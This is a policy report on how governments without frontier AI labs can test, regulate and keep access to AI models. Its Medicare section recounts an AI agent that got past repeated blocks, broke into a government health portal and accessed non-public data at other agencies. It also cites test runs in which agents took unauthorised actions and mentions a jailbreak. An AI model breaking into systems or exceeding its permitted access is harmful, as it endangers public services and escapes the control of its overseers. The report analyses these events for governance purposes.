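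Adan and colleagues object that contributors in this arrangement have little control. In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. The public record shows no case of Kenya running a model itself, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the lead institute's automated graders were least reliable. But the network knows this because Kenyan staff graded the same answers by hand, so the arrangement helped reveal the error even though it left Kenya unable to repeat the test alone. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role, and the documents don't show whether either country chose it.

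English-only teams have had the tools to test other languages for years, but much of the recent work came from people with a personal or national interest in the languages. Gaikwad draws a parallel with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Researchers had documented by 2005 that skin colour affected the readings, but nobody fixed the problem. In 2020 another team found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The field had lacked someone with a reason to act on what was already known. A researcher from Lagos working in London may have that reason, but an institute that answers to the Nigerian public is more likely to keep testing after her project ends.

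Continued testing matters because developers release new models every few months, and results for Gemma 2 are a poor guide to how Gemma 4 will behave. All twelve African projects relied on grants, free computing credits or other support with an end date, and none documented access to a model before its release. Institutes in the hubs have that access for some models, so they have a better chance of finding a gap while the developer can still fix it. They could add Hindi, Hausa and Kiswahili to their routine tests now, with people in India, Nigeria and Kenya writing the questions and checking the grades.

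## What governments without frontier labs can assess and regulate

A government without a frontier lab may want to run its own tests of models in more languages, learn what the newest models can do, obtain information that developers would rather keep private, and limit the damage when an AI system breaks into a hospital's network. Most of these jobs depend on companies in other countries, which makes them harder than regulating a local bank or factory.

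The work has five steps, and each needs a different mix of resources.

| Step | Staff | Money and compute | Access | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public evidence | A few analysts who can judge a technical report | Salaries | None | None |
| Test released models | A small team of engineers | Cloud computing and usage fees | A customer account or a download | None |
| Test before release | Specialists whom developers trust with secrets | High salaries and secure systems | The developer's permission | None if the developer agrees |
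| Compel disclosure | Lawyers, and engineers who can check the answers | Moderate | The developer's records | A binding duty with a penalty |
| Respond to incidents | Security staff on call day and night | Monitoring across all agencies | The government's own logs, and often the developer's | A duty to report, with a deadline |

Legal authority over AI developers and the expertise to test their models do not always go together. The European Union can demand documents from developers but buys testing expertise from outside groups such as METR, while Britain has no legal right to see the unreleased models it tests.

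Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared the laws, guidance and strategies of nineteen national jurisdictions and the EU as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 382 provisions on assessing risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses and reporting incidents. Only 22% were in binding law, and nearly half were recommendations. The survey covers what public bodies may do, but not whether they have the staff or money to do it. Schwab and her co-authors acknowledge that the EU does so well partly because some of the survey's categories come from the EU's AI Act.

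### What a government can learn without permission

Reading published test reports takes the fewest resources of any step. Developers publish these reports with many of their major releases, and groups such as METR and UK AISI publish their own. A ministry needs a few people who can tell a strong result from a weak one and know which colleagues to warn. Even this expertise can be scarce. Iluobe and Selvan rate Kenya's national AI strategy fairly high for its attention to safety, but they think the safety language in African strategies probably goes beyond what the countries' institutions can carry out.

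Developers also choose what to publish. Of the risk-assessment provisions Schwab and colleagues found, fewer than a quarter require sending the finished assessment to a named authority.

A government can gather its own evidence by testing released models. Its engineers can question a closed model through an ordinary customer account, although the developer's terms may forbid some of the most revealing tests. They can run any test they like on an open-weight model. Free testing software is also available. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect, which UK AISI built and published. Singapore's government offers companies two voluntary tools, a toolkit called AI Verify that names specific technical attacks and a starter kit for testing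 applications built on language models.

How much a government can learn by testing the models it can download depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. If that still holds, a government that takes a month to test a new open model will learn what systems at that level can do about four months after a closed model first reached it. The gap could be larger for a particular ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

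The gap is wider if measured from when a developer first has a model, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 ran on a model that the public could not yet use, so Australia could not have learned about it by testing released models.

For some purposes, open-weight models are the right ones to test. A health ministry worried about criminals using AI to design a toxin has particular reason to worry about models that anyone can download, because nobody can switch them off. The ministry learns less about closed products from these tests, because two models with the same knowledge of chemistry may refuse quite different requests, and only a test of each model's safeguards will show the difference.

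### Testing before release

Britain has the best-funded public body for this work. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, UK AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting strong technical staff even though companies pay more. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions across ten test runs.

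Britain is a borderline case of a country without a frontier lab, because Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner. Schwab and colleagues count Britain as having none. Parliament could place duties on DeepMind's London operations but has not. Britain has twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI, all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none binds model developers. UK AISI therefore depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, which lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked them to let American agencies review new models first. The American institute has less than a sixth of UK AISI's budget, but the American government has far more power over the companies.

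Canada and Japan also test by agreement. Canada's 2026 AI strategy promises a larger institute, and the national research council recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. However, an expert interviewed by Schwab's team said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Australia's AI Safety Institute opened in early 2026 with A$30 million, about a quarter of UK AISI's annual spending. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes the institute's role as purely advisory, while existing regulators enforce laws that predate AI agents.

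Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If engineers in Tokyo or Ottawa discover a dangerous flaw, they can tell the developer, publish the result or warn other parts of their government, but they can't order the developer to fix it.

### Making developers disclose

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government without a frontier lab. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, order changes, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European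 market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

These powers are only months old, and parts of the system are still weak. The most detailed safety rules are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it. The law requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline, so it is hard to show that a report came late. Schwab and colleagues also cite a 2025 assessment that the Office has too few resources for its job, which could leave companies to lead in applying the code. The Office has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss of control, and the European Commission has promised to fund its own evaluation capacity by 2027.

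South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the survey to have placed binding duties of this kind on developers. Its rules apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, are state of the art, and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore in the EU's highest category but outside Korea's. Schwab's team writes in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but in the detailed findings it counts a Korean article that does. The inconsistency may arise because the law covers "AI business operators", a term that includes both companies that build models and companies that only use them.

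The nine governments differ most in what they lack:

| Government | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Test frontier models before release | A legal right to see them |
| EU | Demand information, order changes and impose fines | Enough staff and its own testing capacity |
| South Korea | Require developers to assess and manage risks | A general channel for reporting AI incidents |
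| Japan | Set testing conditions for AI that the government buys | Binding law on general-purpose AI |
| Singapore | Publish test methods and run joint tests | A duty on developers to test |
| India | Call for reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks within six hours | Reporting duties that reach developers |
| Canada | Research and test models by agreement | Any duty to report AI incidents |
| Australia | Advise ministers and regulators | Powers over developers, which the government has promised |
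| Kenya | Write and grade test questions | An enacted law, since its AI bill is still in parliament |

Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers to test generative AI before the government uses it and again after a major update. The guideline isn't law, but a Japanese expert told Schwab's team that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A government that buys a lot of software can get test results this way without passing a statute, at least from companies that want to sell to it.

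### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was looking for figures on public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file.

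Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2:42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

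On the afternoon of 19 September, someone in a minister's office texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to ask whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, and suggested briefing the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute and the prime minister's office heard the same day.

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took 54 days to record what its agent had done and another 29 to send the email, and the agency then took 5 days to close the portal. Local expertise could have shortened each of these periods by a different amount.

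The 54 days were mainly a monitoring failure on both sides. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The portal was an old system that the government has since decided to replace (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the system had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around, so the server may well have recorded detectable signs of the attack. He asked the investigation to find out why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Spotting such signs takes ordinary cybersecurity skill, and expertise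 in AI alignment would have been little help.

People who follow AI closely could still have made a difference. By late July, the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's part in it were public knowledge. One well-informed official in Canberra, with the authority to ask, could have taken this as a sign that the company's agents might have broken in elsewhere and asked every agency to search its logs. If the Medicare logs showed the intrusion, the government would have learned of it about six weeks before the email. This is easier to see in hindsight, and apparently no other government found such a breach this way.

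No Australian law required OpenAI to report, so the 29-day delay was the company's choice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and said it is better to inform the people affected "even with partial information". A 72-hour deadline like the one in Europe's data protection law would have brought the warning forward by about 26 days if OpenAI had obeyed it. Services Australia was also slow. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of its 165 serious data breaches to the privacy regulator.

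A better-known institute might have saved a few of the last five days. If OpenAI's security team had known whom to call at the AI Safety Institute, its warning wouldn't have sat in a public inbox. High-level contact did not help. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive in September, about a week before the company told the government.

No Australian agency could have searched OpenAI's records itself, even with local experts and a much larger budget, because the data belong to OpenAI. In September, ministers believed the agent's visits to three other government sites were normal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five, some of it non-public. The company said its review was using AI models and about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100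 organisations worldwide.

Ministers called the impact minor, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. But the same 88 days could have been disastrous if the agent had been stealing records or shutting down a payment system. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone finding a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

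Experts had warned Australia about the missing legal powers. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) is a press release for a report that drew on 64 experts in AI and public policy. The report's lead author, Greg Sadler, said that no Australian regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose AI. The report was an argument for new rules, but the breach supported Sadler's claim. The review that followed found that the agent had broken no current law, and police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

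HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can test models independently and impose penalties. It also plans to set a deadline for reporting incidents and give some protection to companies that meet it. UA.News, citing The Guardian, reports that ministers will consider requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and maintain safety controls throughout development. Ministers expect to introduce the legislation in 2027.

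### Whether a country can regulate a developer it does not host

Australia's plan depends on American companies obeying an Australian regulator. The main reason to expect this is that they want to sell in Australia. A developer will accept a market's rules as long as the profit from selling there exceeds the cost of complying. If building one product for everyone is cheaper than building a separate one for each country, the strictest large market's rules may become the standard worldwide. The best-known example of this "Brussels effect" is the EU's data protection law, which led companies to rebuild their systems everywhere.

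Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules on AI also change what companies do elsewhere. A company can train one model, sell it everywhere and give extra documents only to European customers, which costs little and changes nothing outside Europe. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signed the code could avoid applying them worldwide only by maintaining a separate model for Europe, which would be expensive.

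Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers have little to gain from trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code is a very effective tool for putting the law into practice, but he thinks the market argument overlooks politics. He expects that as soon as a rule becomes a real burden, the developer will ask the US government for help, and Europe will back down to avoid retaliation. Technical rules could once spread before politicians noticed them, but he thinks AI is now too prominent for that.

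A government without frontier labs can therefore regulate a developer only if the developer would rather comply than leave and the government is willing to risk a quarrel with Washington to enforce the rule. A demanding rule in Kenya would probably fail the first condition, because a developer would lose little by withholding its newest model there. The EU easily meets the first condition, but Leicht doubts that it meets the second.

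Some recent events support him. A White House request interrupted Britain's access to unreleased models. Washington had already criticized Australia for banning young teenagers from social media, and a large fine on OpenAI would probably draw more criticism. But there is little direct evidence on either side, because almost nobody has tried. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would bind developers, but none has become law. The EU's powers are too new to have a record.

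Leicht also thinks regulation does harm. He says it leads American politicians to associate AI safety with foreign interference, and takes up staff and goodwill that safety groups could use to protect their own countries. He wants these groups to work on defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, on the economic damage to countries that own none of the technology, and on preventing conflict. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting other countries' frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that these countries can't match the United States or China at every level of the technology, and warns them against trying to be self-sufficient.

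The Medicare breach supports much of his advice. Better monitoring of government servers could have ended the incident on its first day, and governments can do it without permission from anyone in San Francisco. It would also protect against agents from developers that ignore foreign laws and against criminals who use open-weight models.

Leicht treats building AI in America and using it elsewhere as separate problems for separate governments, and the breach also exposes a weakness in that argument. The agent broke into the portal while OpenAI was still testing the model and had not released it anywhere, so a risk from development reached Australia directly. Schwab and her co-authors conclude that most middle powers have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their rules apply to platforms, government suppliers and companies that use AI. Such rules would not have covered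 this agent, because nobody in Australia had deployed it. Even the EU's law may not cover an unreleased model, because its duties mainly concern models on the European market.

A duty to report incidents is a good answer to this problem because it costs developers little and is easy to defend. Australia would be asking what happened on its own servers, which is hard to portray as an attempt to control American research. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. That was easy to say while apologising, but the company would find it awkward to fight the rule later. A middle-sized country could probably meet both conditions with a reporting duty, and even a small one might if it copied a larger neighbour's wording. A rule that let Australia delay a model's release would be much harder to enforce.

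Giving testing institutes more power is riskier, even though they already have the engineers and lack only the authority. Developers may share unreleased models with UK AISI partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If Parliament let it block releases, it would no longer need their goodwill, but it would have to be ready to use that power against American companies that had stopped cooperating. Britain could reduce the risk by leaving the institute as it is and giving a separate regulator the power to demand information. But the companies would know that the two share findings, so the separation might not reassure them for long.

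Leicht has since become more ambitious. He now wants allied democracies to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum. The annual cost of $125 billion is more than two-fifths of all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Governments that succeeded would have their own developers to inspect and regulate, but also new safety problems. Few of the countries in the survey could pay even a small part of the cost, but most could afford a monitored network, a duty officer to answer calls at night, and a law specifying whom OpenAI should call.

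## Whether spreading capacity protects it from political shocks

Britain's loss of access to unreleased models in the autumn of 2026 was one of several political shocks to AI safety work within two years, and all of them began in Washington. Supporters of spreading the field argue that if an American president weakens an institute or cuts off a company, researchers in London or Ottawa can carry on. Whether they can depends on what the shock takes away, because a foreign team with its own staff and budget may still need American companies for the models it studies.

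### The shocks of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and described the AI institute as "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported expected cuts of up to 500 of about 3,400 staff and described the institute as effectively finished. According to Axios (2025), NIST dismissed 73 people in early March, far fewer than expected. Of these, 42 came from the offices that handle chip subsidies, and none were technical staff.

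On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre kept its voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and gained the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The statement's text supports both Carvao's (2025) reading, that the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation, and MacKenzie's in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the core mission stayed the same under a new name.

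The centre was disrupted further in 2026. One director left in April after only days in the job. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), and the head of NIST has run the centre since. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its test results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also cites two former officials, speaking anonymously, who said the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.

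Meanwhile the government was in a dispute with Anthropic, which was worried about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones and had insisted on contract terms limiting how the government could use its models. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic is challenging that ruling.

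The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk affects government purchasing, and nothing suggests that it stopped any safety test. Its effect on developers' incentives could be more serious. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. Any developer that builds limits into its models and sells to the Pentagon could face the same designation.

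On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export control order for its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5, had gone on general release that week. The order suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models before release (ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)).

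The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that the technique had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. UK AISI was among the groups that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not prevent the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations.

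The dispute over Britain's access began before the White House request became public. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, and did not publicly explain why (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If the policy did cover every new model, it still allowed British testers to work on Fable 5 before its June launch, perhaps because American officials were testing it in the same weeks.

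The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays the Telegraph's report of 11 October that the administration had changed its mind about the request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By then the request had been public for 17 days. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 was nearly six weeks and may have been longer, because Narayan did not say whether Britain had received that model.

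Six weeks matter when the aim is to find flaws before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers used to receive Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, and that their findings led the company to change its defences.

### People, money and model access

Having capacity in a second country protects best against shocks that affect people. While the American centre was publishing nothing, UK AISI kept testing and reporting. So did METR, an independent group in Berkeley, whose report on the Hugging Face attack appeared in August, when Congress began asking about the centre's lack of publications. METR therefore kept the public informed about as well as a foreign government did. Neither could replace the centre in advising American officials.

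A foreign base does not always protect people. The June order restricted access by nationality, regardless of location, so a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic would have lost access in Toronto just as she did in San Francisco. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, notes that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. If the order had lasted, an institute abroad would have been useful to them mainly as somewhere to work.

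The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China, according to Fortune (2026). If he was right, safety teams with openings in London or Singapore might have kept some of them in the field. The order lasted 18 days and probably moved few people, but a series of such orders could move many. A commentator in the same article guessed that some people worried about existential risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. That is possible, but locking safety staff out of the models also hinders safety work.

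None of these shocks cut off much money for safety work, and the centre's budget was already small. The greater danger is a change of priorities at Coefficient Giving, the field's main donor. Ten sites that depend on one foundation could all lose their funding in the same month, much as clinics in many countries did when the United States cut health aid in 2025. UK AISI is safe from this because British taxpayers fund it, but it is exposed to British budget cuts.

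Being outside the United States made it harder to get access to models. The White House's September request concerned British testers, and American groups could continue their work. The June order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. A London team with twice the staff and money would still have had to wait for Mythos 5.1. Researchers working on theory or open-weight models could continue in every country, so how well a foreign base protects safety work depends on how much of that work needs unreleased American models.

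### A calculation with two sites

Suppose each site has a 20% chance each year of a local shock that stops its work, such as a budget cut or a hostile minister, and that shocks in different countries are independent. Suppose also that all sites test models from the same few companies and have a 10% chance each year of losing access together.

A single site keeps working only if it avoids both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It therefore fails 28% of the time. Two sites both fail if access disappears, or if access continues and each has its own local shock:

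0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.136

Suppose *n* sites share a risk *s* of a shock that shuts them all down, and each also has an independent local risk *q*. The chance that all fail is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ. Adding sites quickly shrinks the second term but does not reduce the shared risk.

| Number of sites | All fail, shared risk 10% | All fail, shared risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
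| 2 | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The second site lowers the chance of total failure by 14.4 percentage points, and the third lowers it by only 2.9 more. With two sites in place, halving the shared risk would lower it by 4.8 points, more than adding any number of sites would.

The percentages are illustrative, and their assumptions are open to dispute. Local shocks may not be independent, because governments copy one another and a recession can hit several budgets at once. If a local shock at one site raises the chance of one at the other to 50%, both sites fail 19% of the time instead of 13.6%. The 10% may also be too low. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June order could be the start of treating AI development as a security matter. But access came back within weeks both times, so a "failure" in the table may mean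 about a month of disruption rather than a year.

The access risk also falls unevenly. If it affects only sites outside the United States, as the September request did, an American site fails 20% of the time and a foreign site 28%. An American and a foreign site fail together only 5.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for two foreign sites. This favours keeping a strong base in America and building a second one abroad over moving the field out of the country. An order like June's, which led Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, would still stop both sites.

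Spreading a fixed number of staff across sites doesn't reduce the average loss. The expected loss is 28% of their work whether a hundred researchers work at one site or fifty work at each of two. But spreading them out makes it much more likely that somebody is working at any given time. That is valuable for responding to incidents or warning the public about a dangerous model, where having nobody available could be disastrous. It is less valuable for a long research programme, which can usually absorb an interruption.

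### Reducing the shared risk

UK AISI's access still rests on voluntary agreements with developers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Asked how long the October arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit). Parliament could make testing before release a condition of selling in Britain. Such a law would be easy to write, but it would bind only the developer, and the White House could still order the developer to withhold a model. A company ordered by Britain to hand over a model and by the US to withhold it would almost certainly obey the US, even if it had to leave the British market.

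An agreement between the two governments would address the American side directly. Even a promise of two months' notice would let testers finish work already under way. A president could break the promise, but breaking a written commitment to an ally has consequences that withdrawing an informal favour does not. An agreement is probably the cheapest way to protect access to the newest closed models.

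Researchers can test open-weight models without permission from Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A team that lost access to American models could therefore still study hacking abilities about half a year behind those of the leading closed models, provided it already had the computers and some practice with open-weight models.

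Both models are Chinese, so using them adds a dependence on Beijing, but the two governments' decisions are at least partly separate. If each supply of models had an independent 10% chance of failing each year, both would fail in 1% of years, and the chance of two sites being stopped together would fall from 13.6% to about 5%. These figures overstate the benefit, because researchers cannot test Anthropic's safeguards on a DeepSeek model and a serious trade war might end both supplies at once.

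Another option for a country is to make something the AI industry cannot do without. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two co-authors (2026) argue that the best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect Washington to restrict the best models more tightly, and they advise middle powers to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They consider such positions valuable in almost every future they examine, but the investment can take decades. Their example is Taiwan, which began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

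Supply-chain leverage works better in a large dispute than a small one. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, could threaten to withhold them if America cut Dutch firms off from AI altogether. Few people would believe the same threat over a six-week delay for a team of testers. The threat also works only on a government that considers its allies' reactions. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the administration gave those reactions no serious thought when it issued the June order, because it was responding to a domestic cybersecurity worry and export controls were the most readily available tool. He concludes that no economic interdependence truly constrains such an administration.

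*The Moonshot* is also the most detailed argument for a sovereign model, one that a country or group of countries builds and controls itself. Leicht argues from the premises that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage and that the United States is too unreliable a supplier. If both hold, an ally needs its own frontier model, whatever it costs. He says he has been sceptical of this but that the evidence for both premises is growing. He also invites readers who find the plan absurd to treat it as proof that the idea could never work.

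He thinks no single country could pay for the project, so he proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, as he doubts they would risk their security ties with America now. He expects Washington to press members on trade and defence, and to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave. The members would therefore have to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that is hard to withdraw. Governments would also have to explain the spending to voters.

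A sovereign model is far too expensive as a way of protecting safety research. Leicht's estimate of its yearly cost is about 220 times what the donors on Manifund's list gave to AI safety in 2025. It would also protect the wrong kind of access. European testers could examine the European model whenever they liked, but the AI agents that might break into European hospitals would mostly still come from American companies. Another frontier developer would add to the competition that many safety researchers want to slow down. If the project never reached the frontier, testers would have a model little better than an open-weight one they could have downloaded for free. The best reasons for a sovereign model concern national independence, and a government that finds them convincing would also gain some testing capacity.

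### Volatile governments and small teams

Moving capacity abroad also exposes it to another government's politics. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, so a minister could probably reorganise it without a vote in Parliament. Three prime ministers have held office since it opened in 2023. Ministers removed "safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before the US government did the same to its own institute. A new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in 2024, including a supercomputer for Edinburgh that it revived the following year.

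So far the British institute has fared better through these changes than its American counterpart. But three years is a short record, and ministers short of money could see a testing agency with no legal powers as an easy cut. America also has protections that a government institute in a smaller country may lack. A court struck down one of the designations against Anthropic, and METR does not answer to any minister. Paying for an independent group in Berkeley may protect the work from a hostile president about as well as paying for a government team in Canberra, as long as the group does not depend on the president's government for access or money.

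The other objection is that dividing the field may leave teams too small to be useful. In the example, two sites protect the work because either can do the job alone. If each has only half the people the job needs, the work stops whenever either site fails. That happens 42.4% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 28% for a single full-size site.

Nobody appears to have measured how small a testing team can be and still do useful work, and the answer surely varies with the task. A few people can run published tests on a new open model. Building something like UK AISI's simulated 32-step network attack takes specialists whom a team of eight is unlikely to have. Small institutes could each be useful by dividing the work, with Canada testing models' cyberattack abilities and Japan testing biological risks. But if the Japanese team closed, nobody would be testing biological risks.

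Protection against political shocks therefore requires some deliberate duplication, which looks wasteful in years without a shock and is an obvious target for budget cuts. Two or three institutes could each keep enough staff to do only the most urgent jobs, such as checking a new model for dangerous cyber abilities, and share the rest of the work. They could also practise taking over one another's tests, starting with open-weight models, which they can all obtain.

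## Legitimacy of global rules when few countries have the expertise

Two or three well-staffed institutes could keep testing AI models through a political crisis, but most governments would still depend on foreign experts to tell them what the models can do and which rules make sense. People who want to spread expertise often argue that governments will reject rules they had no part in writing, or sign them and then ignore them. This argument is about legitimacy, which gives people a reason to accept a rule even when it is burdensome and nobody can force them to follow it.

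### Why people accept rules

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999), his study of the European Union. A rule has input legitimacy when people accept it because they, or representatives they chose, took part in making it, and output legitimacy when people accept it because it works. For example, few airline passengers know who writes the rules on aircraft maintenance, but they accept them because aircraft rarely crash.

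Results are a weaker basis for accepting AI safety rules than aviation rules, because passengers can see that planes land safely, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented. A minister in Accra or Lima has to take an expert's word that a limit on AI training is necessary, so she will care more about who wrote the rule and whether anyone she trusts has checked the reasoning.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a fuller standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought the consent of states was too weak a test, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often can't afford to refuse. Global democracy was too demanding a test, because the world lacks the institutions for it. Their own standard asks for the continuing consent of democratic states, together with:

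- minimal moral acceptability, which means that the institution does not persistently violate basic human rights;
- comparative benefit, which means that states could not get the same benefits from a feasible alternative;
- institutional integrity, which means that it follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals.

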